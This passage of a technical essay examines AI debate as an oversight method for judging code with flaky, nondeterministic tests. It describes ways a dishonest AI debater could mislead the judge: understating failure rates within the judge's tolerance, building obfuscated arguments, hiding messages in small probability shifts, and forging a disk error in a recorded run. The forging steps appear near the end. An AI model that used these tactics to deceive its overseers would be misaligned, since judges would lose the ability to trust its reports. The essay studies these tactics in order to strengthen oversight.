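No published debate experiment appears to deliberately use nondeterministic tests or forged test output, or to let the judge run the code. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) includes tool use, but to give the debater an advantage over the judge. The reviewers who ran code in the study by Shen and colleagues were not in a debate, and the patches they reviewed gave stable test results.

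The missing experiment could use pairs of programs like the original and the repaired job queue, which differ only in whether the fault is present. Researchers would choose faults with known failure rates, such as 1 in 10, 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000, and add some correct programs with flaky tests. In some debates both sides would be honest. In others, the researchers would instruct or train the critic to make false allegations, or the proposer to make false dismissals. One judge would only read the debate, another would also see the debaters' logs, some forged, and a third could run the test a limited number of times. The researchers would count how often each judge rejected a correct program or approved a faulty one, and compare this with the same judge without debaters. If the judge who can run the test does well at 1 in 10 but no better than the judge who only reads the debate at 1 in 2,000,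 then letting judges run the test is not enough to stop either tactic.

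## What does debate theory guarantee when outcomes are random?

Debate theory studies mathematically which rules let a weak judge reach the right verdict even if one debater lies as cleverly as possible. Its guarantees are strongest when every run of a computation gives the same result. When results are random, the judge can check a stated failure rate only to within a tolerance, and the job queue's failure rate of 1 in 2,000 is smaller than that tolerance. The theory also explains why spot checks work badly on a claim that no run ever fails.

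### One wrong step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, start with computations that involve no chance. "Doubly efficient" means that an honest debater needs little more work than solving the problem would take, and the judge needs far less. The proposer claims that a program gives a certain output, and the debate then has three steps:

1. The proposer writes out the whole computation, ending with the output.
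2. The critic points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge redoes that step, using the few earlier values it depends on. If the step is right, the proposer wins. If not, the critic wins.

If the output is right, the proposer can write out the true computation, and every step will pass the check. A computation that leads to a wrong output must contain at least one wrong step, which the critic can find by running the program and comparing the steps. The honest side therefore always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

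The judge's work hardly grows with the length of the computation. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a circuit of s logic gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

All this depends on the computation having only one correct transcript, or written record. In that case, if the critic's run differs from the proposer's, at least one must contain a mistake. This doesn't hold for the job queue, where two runs with different schedules can both be correct.

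A dishonest proposer could therefore win with the original, faulty queue by writing out one of the many runs in which the customer pays once. Every step of that run is correct, so the critic has no error to point to, even if it knows that other runs go wrong.

The debaters can restore a single correct transcript by again treating the schedule as part of the input. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras give a suitable version of the protocol, in which one side first supplies a witness, meaning extra information that makes its claim checkable. In the job queue, the critic would be that side. It names a schedule and writes out the run that follows from it, and the proposer has to find a wrong step. If the schedule really leads to a double charge, the critic wins. If the proposer has repaired the queue, no schedule leads to a double charge, so any run the critic writes out that ends in one must contain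 a wrong step, which the proposer can find.

Requiring critics to name the schedule that causes a failure would stop false allegations completely, because any allegation without one would be rejected. But it would also silence an honest critic that saw one double charge in 2,000 runs and doesn't know which schedule caused it. The original theory of Irving, Christiano and Amodei avoided this problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who could search every schedule, as real debaters can't.

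### A debate about probabilities

The second protocol in the 2023 paper handles computations with random steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mainly had human judgement in mind. In their example, an AI reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and at one step it must decide whether a study has a clear flaw. The proposer says a person would see a flaw with probability 75%. If the critic objects, human raters look at the study, and the proposer wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. The same mathematics applies to other random answers from outside, so it can also cover when an operating system switches threads.

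The proposer claims that the computation outputs "yes" with a probability above 2/3. The theorem covers only cases where this is true or where the probability is below 1/3. The debaters build one random run together, repeating these moves for each step:

1. The proposer states the probability p̂ that the step gives 1 rather than 0, given the run so far.
2. Each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. Call these zA and zB.
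3. They add the numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, which mathematicians write as z = zA + zB mod 1.
4. The step gives 1 if z is at most p̂, and 0 otherwise.
5. The critic can abort the debate if it thinks that the proposer has cheated, for example by stating a false p̂.

If the critic never aborts, the result of the last step is the verdict. If the critic aborts, the judge examines only the disputed step, sampling it many times from its real source and comparing the observed share of 1s with p̂. The proposer loses if the gap reaches a set tolerance and wins otherwise.

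In moves 2 and 3, the debaters jointly draw a random number z that neither can bias alone. Suppose the proposer wants a small z and always supplies 0.1. If the critic's number is 0.95, z is 0.05, and if the critic's number is 0.30, z is 0.40. Adding 0.1 only shifts the critic's number, wrapping around at 1, so z is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1 as long as the critic chooses evenly over that range. The draw is therefore fair if at least one debater is honest. As with sealed seeds, neither debater may see the other's number first, so the protocol gets each number from a separate copy of the debater that has no information about the other number.

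A dishonest proposer thus can't steer the draw, and it can't state a badly wrong probability without risking an abort. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side wins at least 3/5 of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises this arbitrarily close to 1. They also had a computer check the proof. The code, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, covers the protocol's correctness and the number of samples each party needs. It replaces the two numbers with outside randomness, and its constants differ somewhat from the published constants used below.

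### How small errors add up

A proposer can also lie a little at every step. Suppose two workers compete for a job 2,200 times, and the computation outputs "yes" if no customer pays twice. With the original queue, the probability of "yes" is (1 − 1/2,000)^2,200, which is just under 1/3. If the proposer states a failure rate of 0 for each time the workers compete, the probability appears to be 1. Each statement is off by only 0.0005, but the resulting probability is off by 0.67.

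The theorem therefore needs a limit on how fast errors can add up. A computation is K-Lipschitz if, whenever the probability of each random answer changes by at most ε, the probability of "yes" changes by at most K × ε. In symbols:

|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| ≤ K × max over z of |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

Here M is the computation, x is its input, O is the true source of random answers, O′ is any other source, and z is a query that M might send to a source. A single contest between two workers has K = 1, because an error of 0.0005 in the stated rate shifts the result by 0.0005. The batch of 2,200 contests has K = 2,200. In general, K can be as large as the number of steps.

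The judge has to be stricter when K is larger. The protocol sets d = 150 × K. After an abort, the judge draws 192 × d² × ln 100 samples and rejects the stated probability only if it is off by at least 1/(4d).

### The job queue passes the check

The published protocol approves the faulty job queue. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't discuss such a case, but it follows directly from their constants.

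With a single contest (K = 1 and d = 150), the judge draws about 20 million samples and rejects an error of 1/600 (about 0.0017) or more. A dishonest proposer states a failure rate of 0 when the true rate is 1 in 2,000, and the critic aborts. The judge runs the test 20 million times, which takes about 460 days at 2 seconds a run, and sees about 10,000 double charges. The measured rate of about 0.0005 differs from the stated rate by well below 1/600, so the judge has to rule for the proposer.

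The critic loses this debate because it tells the truth. The honest critic in the published proof would have said nothing, because it aborts only when its own estimate differs from the stated probability by at least 1/(2d), which is 1/300 here.

The theorem is sound, but it settles whether "yes" has a probability above 2/3 or below 1/3, and the faulty queue passes 99.95% of its runs. The same check would work well for some disputes about a rate requirement. If a proposer says that 2% of runs are slow and the true figure is 20%, the judge will catch the 18-percentage-point error. But for a universal requirement, the judge needs a different rule, under which one genuine double charge refutes a stated rate of 0.

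The debaters could instead argue about the batch of 2,200 contests. The repaired queue always completes the batch without a double charge, and the faulty one does so less than a third of the time, so the theorem's guarantee now distinguishes them. But with K = 2,200, the judge would have to draw about 96 trillion samples, which would take 6 million years at 2 seconds each. Running the batch directly would take the judge 73 minutes and, if the queue is faulty, give about a two-in-three chance of seeing a double charge.

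A tighter analysis would greatly reduce the number of runs the judge needs. The tolerance for this batch is about 1 in 1.3 million, and a judge who only has to distinguish a rate of 0 from a rate that high could do so with about 4 million runs. That is still far more work than running the batch. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the protocol saves the judge work only when K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps, but in this batch K grows as fast as the number of contests.

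### Misreports too small to challenge

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, later studied what a proposer can do inside the tolerance by shifting every stated probability slightly in a chosen direction. They proved that for shifts below 1/(16d), an honest critic will almost never abort, and the proposer's chance of winning stays within about 1 percentage point of what it should be.

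They were worried about a proposer that uses the small shifts to convey something the debate isn't about, not about wrong verdicts. For example, in a debate on whether a bridge is unsafe, it might choose evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. Each shift is tiny, but over a long debate they can reveal a lot. For K = 1, the limit of 1/(16d) is 1 in 2,400, so the theorem doesn't quite cover the job queue's misreport of 1 in 2,000. The misreport still gets through because the judge tolerates errors of up to 1 in 600.

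Holland and colleagues propose letting the critic also challenge the average error over the last N steps. Averaging partly cancels out chance errors but not a consistent shift, so the smallest shift that the judge can reliably detect falls to 1/(d√N). However, the judge has to sample all N steps.

For a shift of 1 in 2,000 and K = 1, the window must cover at least 178 steps. A window of that length would catch a proposer that understated the failure rate in all 178 steps, but not one that lied about a race between threads in only one step, because the average would then be off by only 1 in 356,000.

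### Which claims can a judge spot-check?

Whether a few random checks can expose a lie depends on how many parts of the argument must be false for the conclusion to be false. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, illustrate this with the claim that most papers in a field support some assumption. Suppose a debater lists two thirds of the papers as supporting it. If at most half actually do, then at least a sixth of all the papers are wrongly listed. A critic who picks a listed paper at random therefore has at least a (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4, chance of finding one that doesn't support the assumption.

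If the debater had claimed 50 papers out of 99, one wrong listing would overturn the majority, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it.

Two claims about the job queue differ in the same way. Suppose the proposer lists 1,000 runs of the speed test, of which at least 950 must finish in time, and says that 980 did. If the requirement is not met, at least 31 of those 980 must be false. But if the proposer lists 1,000 schedules and says that none causes a double charge, a single bad schedule makes the claim false:

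| Claim | False parts needed to make the claim false | Chance that one random check finds a false part |
|---|---|---|
| Most papers agree (two thirds listed) | a sixth of all papers | 1 in 4 |
| Most papers agree (50 of 99 listed) | 1 | 1 in 50 |
| At least 950 of 1,000 runs are fast enough (980 listed) | 31 | about 1 in 32 |
| None of 1,000 schedules causes a double charge | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

About 95 random checks would give the judge a 95% chance of exposing the lie about speed, but less than a 10% chance for the schedules.

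The last claim is a logical AND, because schedule 1 must be safe, schedule 2 must be safe, and so on. If only one of N schedules is bad, a random check has a 1/N chance of finding it. N is usually very large. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and two threads of twenty steps each in about 138 billion.

Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, ρ. They assign each part of the argument a weight so that every set of parts whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. If the conclusion is false, a critic who picks one part with probability proportional to its weight has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. For the two-thirds majority, ρ is 4. For an AND of N true parts, each part needs a weight of 1, so ρ is N.

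In this protocol, the proposer splits its claim into parts. The critic can win at once by showing that the sensitivity is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, the critic picks a part by weight, the proposer splits that part in turn, and after d rounds the judge checks what is left. (This d is unrelated to the d in the earlier protocol.) A false claim loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so the debaters repeat the debate enough times to make a loss nearly certain.

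Splitting the schedules into smaller groups doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the proposer halves a set of about a million schedules 20 times. Each round has two parts, so ρ is 2. But a critic choosing at random has to pick the half containing the bad schedule 20 times in a row, which again has about a one in a million chance. A critic who already knows the bad schedule can reach it in 20 rounds.

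Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better than theirs if the debaters and the judge can learn about the parts only by querying them one at a time. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, reach a similar conclusion for a judge facing a single AI with no opponent. Spot checks work if the result would still hold with a small share of wrong answers, but the judge may have to check every answer if the result depends on all of them.

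Those limits assume that the source of the answers is a black box. This makes sense for human judgement, because nobody can read the "code" that produces it, but anyone can read the job queue's code. A proposer who has repaired the queue can replace the list of schedules with three statements that together cover every schedule: only one worker can succeed in claiming a job, a worker charges once and only after its claim succeeds, and nothing releases a claimed job. This is still an AND, but over three parts instead of billions, so if any part is false, a random check has at least a 1 in 3 chance of picking a false one. The proposer still has to defend each part, for example by showing that the database claims jobs in one indivisible step.

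### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest debater can also split a false claim into parts so that nobody, including the debater itself, can tell which part is false. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a number that is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and claims that no interval contains one. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without factoring the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. Obfuscated arguments also arose unplanned in earlier debate experiments.

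In prover-estimator debate, the proposed remedy, the critic becomes an estimator that gives each part a probability of being true, so it doesn't have to find the false part. The proposer then picks one of these probabilities, says whether it is too high or too low, and earns points only if it is right about the direction. Suppose one of 1,000 intervals contains a factor, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each interval a 1 in 1,000 chance. The proposer can't find a probability that is noticeably wrong, so it earns almost no points.

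An honest estimator can therefore compete with a dishonest proposer without much more computing power. This guarantee holds on average over many questions, whereas the guarantee in Li and colleagues' newer protocol applies to each question separately.

An honest proposer can count on winning only if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. (The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an earlier definition of stability that led to an error in the main theorem.) Li and colleagues showed that stability and sensitivity measure the same thing, so ρ is again 4 for the two-thirds majority and 1,000 for a list of 1,000 schedules that must all be safe.

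A dishonest critic can exploit this. Suppose the proposer has repaired the job queue and supports the repair with a list of 1,000 safe schedules. The critic claims that exactly one of them fails and that each is equally likely to be the one. These claims imply that a bug certainly exists, but the probability given to each schedule is only 1 in 1,000 too high, so the proposer gains almost nothing by disputing any single probability. Retreating to ever lower failure rates works in much the same way, because each claimed rate is too low for the judge's checks to refute.

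Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol rejects some true claims, since it can't tell a true but unstable argument from a false one. In their code-review example, the proposer has to supply enough reliable tests that doubt about any one of them wouldn't overturn the conclusion. They also suggest that future protocols could treat precise claims separately and require machine-checked proofs for the mathematical ones. "No schedule causes a double charge" is a precise claim, and with a proof of it, the judge wouldn't need to sample schedules.

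### How an unreproducible allegation differs

A critic who alleges a failure that nobody can reproduce sounds like the honest debater in the prime-number example. Both say there is a fault they can't locate. In both disputes, nearly every check finds nothing, whether or not the fault exists.

But the honest debater in the prime-number example has separate proof that a fault exists, because the judge can repeat the quick test. The judge should therefore ask a critic how it knows that the code can fail. An honest critic of the original queue can point to the gap between the check and the write, which the repaired queue doesn't have. An honest critic that saw a single failure may be unable to explain it, though, so a critic that can't answer isn't necessarily lying.

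The two problems also differ in how easily a known flaw can be demonstrated. Once someone names a factor, one division settles the dispute, but a judge who runs exactly the right test on the faulty queue will still nearly always see the test pass. No realistic amount of computing power would let the honest debater in the prime-number example find a factor, whereas the queue fails at random, so its honest critic can expose the fault with enough runs under the right conditions.

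In code review, the closest match to an obfuscated argument is a defense of faulty code in which the proposer lists many schedules and claims that each is safe. One of these claims is false, but perhaps neither side knows which. If the critic can find the unsafe schedule and make the program follow it, the result no longer depends on chance, and the judge can settle the dispute by checking one step.

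## How can an honest debater make a rare failure repeat?

An honest critic can often make a rare failure happen on nearly every run by recreating the conditions that cause it. This makes it fairer to require critics to show a failure that repeats. In the original job queue, plain reruns produce a double charge only about once in 2,000 runs, but a critic can force the two workers into the order that causes it. If a dishonest critic forces the same order in the repaired queue, the customer is still charged only once.

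The method depends on the suspected cause:

| Suspected cause | What the critic does | What it gives the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | pauses the program at one point | the line and the length of the pause |
| Test order | shuffles the tests | an order that fails |
| Unspecified iteration order | shuffles collections within the language's rules | the seed of a failing shuffle |
| Thread schedule | takes over the switching between threads | the failing schedule |
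| Load or scarce resources | limits processor time, memory, disk or network | the limits |

### Add a delay

Rafi and colleagues used the following procedure for timing faults:

1. Find the point where timing seems to matter, using the bug report, the fix and the code, and insert a short delay there.
2. Run the test 10 times. If it fails much more often than it did without the delay, timing is probably the cause.
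3. Lengthen the delay by 100 milliseconds at a time until 10 out of 10 runs fail.
4. Put the same delay into the fixed version and confirm that the test passes.

In the job queue, the critic puts the delay between the check and the write, so that both workers find the job free and charge the customer. The test starts both workers at almost the same moment, so a delay of 100 milliseconds is probably long enough.

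Step 4 tests whether the delay alone causes the double charge. If the proposer repairs the queue by putting the check and the write inside a lock, and the same delay is added inside that lock, B waits for A to finish, then sees A's name on the job and moves on. The delay also tests the proposer's earlier claim that a lock elsewhere stops the two workers from taking the same job. If that lock exists, the delay won't produce a double charge, and an honest critic will discover its mistake before making the allegation.

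The COLLECTIONS-812 test compares two timestamps, and each extra 100 milliseconds between the two writes adds 10 percentage points to its failure rate. At 900 milliseconds, the test has a 35% chance of failing 10 out of 10 runs, so the procedure may stop slightly too early. Rafi and colleagues used a delay of two seconds, which guarantees different timestamps. The developers' corrected test passes with the same delay.

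We can't tell from this dataset how often the procedure fails, because Rafi and colleagues labelled a test as timing-dependent only if the procedure worked.

### Search for the right place

A critic who has seen one failure may not know where to add a delay to reproduce it. *Automatically Reproducing Timing-Dependent Flaky-Test Failures* (Rahman, Massey and colleagues, 2024) presents FlakeRake, a tool that searches for places where a delay triggers the failure. FlakeRake runs the test and lists every line that calls a timing-related function, such as one that reads the clock or takes a lock. The average test has 76 such lines. FlakeRake then adds delays of up to five seconds at all of them, and if the test fails, it repeatedly halves the list to find a smaller set that causes the same failure.

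FlakeRake reproduced 136 of the 1,167 distinct failures that Alshammari, Morris and colleagues had recorded for *FlakeFlagger*. Running each test 10,000 times on its own reproduced 115, and running the whole test suites 10,000 times reproduced 127. The difference is small, but FlakeRake's failures were much easier to repeat. With its delays in place, 107 of the 136 occurred in more than half of runs, and 93 occurred in nearly every run. Plain reruns didn't reproduce any failure that often.

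One test in logback, a Java logging library, checks that the program sends an email when it logs an error. The test waits up to five seconds for the email. It had failed once in 10,000 runs of the whole suite and never in 10,000 runs on its own. With a delay added just before the line that sends the email, it failed in all 10,000 runs. A judge who relied on reruns without the delay would have dismissed this failure.

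### Save the order or the seed

Some tests fail only when they run after certain other tests. Rafi and colleagues ran each set of tests in 20 random orders. If a test passed in some orders and failed in others, they reran one passing order and one failing order five times each. A critic can give the judge the failing order, and the judge can run it.

Running the tests in 20 random orders is plenty if the failure only needs one test to run before another, since each order has a 50% chance of doing this. But a failure that needs five tests in one particular order appears in only 1 of 120 random orders, so 20 tries will miss it 85% of the time.

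When a failure depends on unspecified iteration order, the critic can use NonDex, a tool that shuffles the results of Java functions whose order the language doesn't specify. If a shuffle makes the test fail, the critic saves its seed so that the judge can repeat it. NonDex only produces orders that the language allows. The proposer can still reply that the company's version of Java never produces the failing order. This may be true, but it only defends the code if the company never has to run it on another version.

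### Control the thread schedule

For races between threads, the critic can use a scheduler designed to find bugs instead of leaving the thread order to the operating system. *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) introduced probabilistic concurrency testing, which has a guaranteed minimum chance of finding a bug in each run.

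The guarantee depends on the bug's depth d, the smallest number of ordering constraints that are enough to trigger it. The job queue's bug has depth 2: A must check before B writes, and B must check before A writes. In each run, the scheduler does the following:

1. It gives every thread a random priority.
2. It picks d − 1 random steps of the run as change points.
3. It always runs the highest-priority thread that isn't waiting for something. When a thread reaches a change point, its priority drops below all the starting priorities.

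For a program with n threads and k steps, a run triggers a bug of depth d with probability at least 1/(n × k^(d−1)). Roughly, 1/n is the chance that the right thread starts with the lowest priority, and each factor of 1/k is the chance that a change point falls on the right step.

Suppose the job-queue test has 2 threads and 100 steps. The bound is then 1/(2 × 100), or 1 in 200, ten times the ordinary failure rate. The true chance is about 1 in 100, because the bug appears whichever worker goes first, as long as the change point falls between that worker's check and its write.

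The scheduler makes few random choices because each extra one can make a bug less likely to appear. If it flipped a coin at every step to decide which thread runs next, a bug that needs one thread to run 20 steps in a row would appear about once in a million attempts.

This method also blocks most of the dishonest critic's retreat. The bound doesn't depend on how rare the failure is in ordinary use, so a critic who lowers the alleged rate from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200,000 gains nothing. Blaming an idle machine doesn't help much either, because the scheduler decides the order of the threads whatever the load. The critic would have to claim a deeper bug instead:

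| Depth of the alleged bug | Minimum chance per run | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence | Time at 2 seconds a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 5 | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 1 in 200 | 600 | 20 minutes |
| 3 | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 33 hours |
| 4 | 1 in 2 million | 6 million | 139 days |

Checking the retreat still takes the judge a lot of computation at depth 3 or 4. But the judge can ask the critic to list the ordering constraints, then run the code directly in that order.

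The guarantee covers only the inputs in the test and only bugs that the test can detect. It is also nearly useless for large programs. Burckhardt and colleagues reduced k, partly by counting only the operations through which threads can affect each other and leaving out stretches where only one thread could run. But k was still about 3 million in a test of Firefox with 12 threads, so the bound for a bug of depth 2 would be 1 in 36 million.

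In practice, the scheduler often does far better than the bound. Pbzip2, a compression program, had a known bug that never appeared in a million runs under heavy load. Random pauses didn't trigger it either. Burckhardt and colleagues triggered it in 70% of runs, where the bound was only about 1 in 10,000. But for a work-sharing queue, their success rate was only 0.2%, compared with 0.1% for random pauses.

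Newer tools make this kind of control practical for ordinary software. In *Fray*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) describe a scheduler for Java programs that needs no changes to the source code. They ran it on 2,664 existing tests from three mature projects and found 18 bugs that could make 371 of the tests fail. Some were known bugs that the developers had been unable to reproduce.

### Limit the machine's resources

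A critic can slow the machine down without changing the code or the scheduler. *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests* (2023) ran tests 300 times under each of 16 combinations of processor, memory, disk and network limits. Nearly half of the flaky tests had significantly different failure rates when resources were scarce.

Running the code on a busy machine can make a rare failure frequent enough for the judge to see. If the job queue fails in 1 of 20,000 runs on an idle machine and 1 of 200 on a busy one, the judge needs about 600 runs instead of 60,000 for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. But load rarely makes a failure certain, and it may raise the rate of several unrelated failures at once. The debater can get better evidence of the cause by adding a delay at one line.

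### AI agents that reproduce failures

The critic in these debates is an AI, and AI agents can do much of this work. In *REINS*, Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang (2026) combined an agent with a controlled scheduler. The agent watches a few runs, reads the relevant code and guesses which order of events would cause a failure. The scheduler then tries to enforce that order and makes the remaining choices at random. If the program doesn't fail, the agent revises its plan or drops the idea.

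The agent triggered the bug in 48 of 52 mostly small programs, and no competing tool triggered it in the other four either. It never needed more than about 100 controlled runs, whereas the other tools sometimes needed thousands. On 75 larger programs with 1,500 planted bugs, it triggered 769, compared with 731 for the best tool without an agent. Zhang and colleagues ran each tool only once, so this difference may be partly luck. They also found six previously unknown bugs in Mozilla software, and Mozilla's developers have fixed three of them.

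One of the Mozilla bugs resembles the job queue. Firefox's JavaScript engine keeps a list of code blocks and a flag that records whether the list is empty. One thread removes the last block but updates the flag slightly later. If another thread adds a block in between, the flag ends up wrong, and the program can skip a safety check and crash. The agent's first plan produced the wrong flag but no crash, because the second thread corrected the flag before anything used it. The agent then required a memory access to happen before that correction, and the program crashed.

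When a plan doesn't produce the failure, the judge should check whether the planned order occurred. If it did, the result is evidence against the critic's explanation, though the critic may have left out a condition. If it didn't, the judge has learned little about what that order would cause.

When Zhang and colleagues ran the agent on five versions of a video encoder, only 18% of its 159 investigations of suspected bugs triggered one. Since even an agent with no reason to lie usually failed to trigger the bugs it suspected, a judge shouldn't accept a critic's plausible story about a race condition until somebody has made the failure happen.

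At Uber, *FlakyGuard* reproduces failures before an AI model tries to repair them. It runs each test up to 1,000 times with a race detector on, which adds randomness to the thread schedule. If nothing fails, it runs the surrounding group of tests another 1,000 times. Over six months, it reproduced 798 of 1,115 flaky tests (72%). This high rate comes from reruns rather than the model's reasoning, and Uber's ticketing system had already reported these tests as flaky.

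Agents do worse on large systems that they can't run freely. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) found that agents diagnosing distributed systems often settled on the first plausible piece of code and rarely resumed searching. They often couldn't run a test to check their answer. In *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026), an agent could read all 406,000 lines of a program, but only the state of the running system recorded the order the threads had run in. The agent's wrong explanations were consistent with everything it could see.

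If the judge can check proofs, a critic can sometimes prove that the bug exists instead of showing a failing run. *Mizzle* (2026) describes a logic in which an agent can prove that a concurrent program has a bug. Agents used the logic to find and verify two previously unknown bugs in Saturn, an open-source library of data structures.

### Does forcing a failure manufacture it?

An ordinary operating system may pause a thread between the job queue's check and its write, and it doesn't promise to resume the thread within any particular time. Adding a delay there makes the failure more likely, but the system already permitted it. One permitted run that charges a customer twice is enough to show that the code is wrong, so the proposer has a poor defence in objecting that any program will fail if someone stops it at the worst possible moment.

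The objection is much stronger when the requirement concerns speed. If the critic adds a five-second delay to a job that should finish within one second, the job will be late however good the code is. FlakeRake had this problem too. Of the 481 failures it produced that never appeared in ordinary runs, 117 were tests that exceeded a time limit. The judge should check that the forced failure matches the one the critic originally reported, as Rahman and colleagues did by comparing stack traces.

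A tool can also create failures that the original program can't have. Li, Kang and colleagues point out that IMUnit, an older tool for controlling Java threads, can cause a deadlock (threads waiting for each other forever) in a program that would not otherwise have one. They designed Fray to keep the program's own locks, so that every bug Fray finds can also happen without Fray.

Injected faults need more justification than delays because they change what the environment does, while a delay only changes when the program's steps happen. If the critic makes the database lose a confirmed write, it has to show that the real database could lose one, just as it would for a failing seed in a simulator. Dropping a network connection is easier to defend because real connections drop.

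Even a legitimate forced failure doesn't show whether the fault is in the code or the test, or how often it would occur naturally. COLLECTIONS-812 fails every time with a two-second delay, yet the fault is in the test. Once the critic has raised the failure rate to 100%, the judge can no longer tell whether the original fault would affect 50 customers a day or one a year. The rate doesn't matter if the company forbids all double charges, but if it tolerates a few, the critic also has to estimate the rate without the delay.

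### Failures that resist these tools

Many failures will not repeat under any of these methods because the conditions that caused them have disappeared. Among the failures that Rahman and colleagues could not reproduce, 472 had errors suggesting temporary network or disk trouble, such as an unknown host or a missing download. A critic who knows which connection dropped can drop it again on purpose, but may not be able to work out what to recreate from the error message alone.

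Some thread bugs also can't be triggered in practice. The agent in REINS sometimes understood what would trigger a bug but still couldn't trigger it, because a variable had to reach a particular value through a long series of thread switches. Some of these switches had to happen in the middle of a single statement, where REINS's scheduler couldn't intervene. After five hours per program, no tool had triggered more than about half of the 1,500 planted bugs, partly because some needed inputs that the researchers hadn't supplied.

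Some failures are also hard to reproduce because processors and compilers can let one thread see another's writes in an unexpected order. These failures don't correspond to any simple sequence of steps, so Fray can miss them. According to *Dynamic Robustness Verification Against Weak Memory (Extended Version)* (2025), researchers have extended probabilistic concurrency testing to these memory effects, so there is some hope of reproducing the failures.

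The tools can even hide a failure, because the code they add changes the program's timing. An honest critic may therefore try every method and still have no evidence except what it recorded when the failure first happened.

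## What does a recorded run prove, and can it be faked?

A recorded run logs a program's nondeterministic inputs and the order in which its threads ran, so that another machine can replay the run exactly. If the replay fails, the judge knows that the code fails with those inputs and that thread order. The judge doesn't know whether the inputs ever occurred, because a dishonest debater can make them up. But even a made-up run proves a bug if the code is supposed to handle everything in it.

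### Why a seed is often not enough

Suppose an honest critic runs the original job queue with seed 7, sees a double charge and gives the seed to the judge. The judge runs the test with seed 7 and sees only one charge. The seed fixed how long each worker waits before trying again, but not when the operating system paused worker A.

Meta (2022), which introduces a tool called Hermit, treats the thread schedule and network responses as hidden inputs to a test. The memory addresses and unique identifiers that the operating system supplies are also hidden inputs, and they differ between runs. A seed fixes the random numbers a test uses but does not control any of these inputs.

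### What a recorder saves

The debugger rr, which began at Mozilla, solves this by recording the hidden inputs. O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, explain how it works. A processor nearly always computes the same result from the same values, so rr doesn't need to save the program's own calculations. It saves what reaches the program from outside:

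- the result of each system call, which is a request to the operating system, such as reading a file or receiving a network message
- each signal (an interruption from the operating system) and the point at which it arrived
- each switch from one thread to another
- each reading of the clock

rr runs only one thread at a time, so the switches settle the order of all the threads' steps. It can't identify a switch by the time on the clock, because the same instructions take slightly longer in some runs than in others. Instead, it counts how many conditional branches (points where the program chooses between two paths) the processor has completed, and notes the values that the processor is working on. During replay, rr runs the thread until both match and then switches.

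During replay, rr copies the saved results into the program's memory at the points where they originally arrived, instead of reading files or contacting the network. If the honest critic records the double charge, then in every replay worker A finds the job free, rr switches to worker B at the same instruction as before, and the customer pays twice.

In four of the five trials by O'Callahan and colleagues, including a set of Firefox tests, programs took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long to run while rr recorded them. The fifth, a software build that normally runs eight jobs in parallel, took nearly eight times as long, partly because rr made the jobs take turns. The job-queue test takes 2 seconds, so 2,000 runs would take the critic about 1.1 hours without recording and 1.8 hours with it, if recording makes each run take 1.6 times as long. The critic can delete the recordings of runs that pass.

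*Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) calls rr's logs quite large and proposes saving only thread scheduling and the messages between threads. But O'Callahan and colleagues say storage has not been a problem in practice. In their trials, the logs grew by 0.08 to 19 megabytes a second, not counting copies of files, so a 2-second run would need less than 40 megabytes.

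A judge can also examine the program's execution during a replay. *OmniLink* (2026) presents a tool for checking concurrent programs and uses rr to pause a replay at the start of a suspicious operation, then step through it one instruction at a time. A judge could do this at the job queue's check and see that worker B found the job free.

### Is it the right program?

A recording is better evidence than a pasted log because the program has to reach the failure by itself. But the judge must check that the recorded program is the one under review. Because rr stores a copy of the program file in the recording and replays that copy, a dishonest critic could record the original queue and present the recording as a run of the repaired one. The judge would then see a real double charge in the wrong program.

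The judge can catch this by building the program from the code under review and comparing the resulting file with the recorded program. The two will match only if the build produces an identical file each time, and many builds don't. The judge should also replay the recording on an isolated machine, because O'Callahan and colleagues assume that nobody has designed the recorded program to attack rr.

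### Forging a disk error

Suppose the repaired job queue saves a receipt to disk after each charge. If the disk reports an error, the worker assumes that the charge failed and puts the job back in the queue. The specification allows this because it says that the program may rely on a working disk. A dishonest critic can then proceed as follows:

1. It records an ordinary run. Worker A claims the job, charges the customer and saves the receipt, and the disk reports success.
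2. It changes one entry in the log, so that saving the receipt returns −1, the usual sign of an error.
3. The rest of the old log no longer fits, because the program now does something else. The critic lets the altered run continue and records what follows. Worker A puts the job back, and worker B claims it and charges the customer again.
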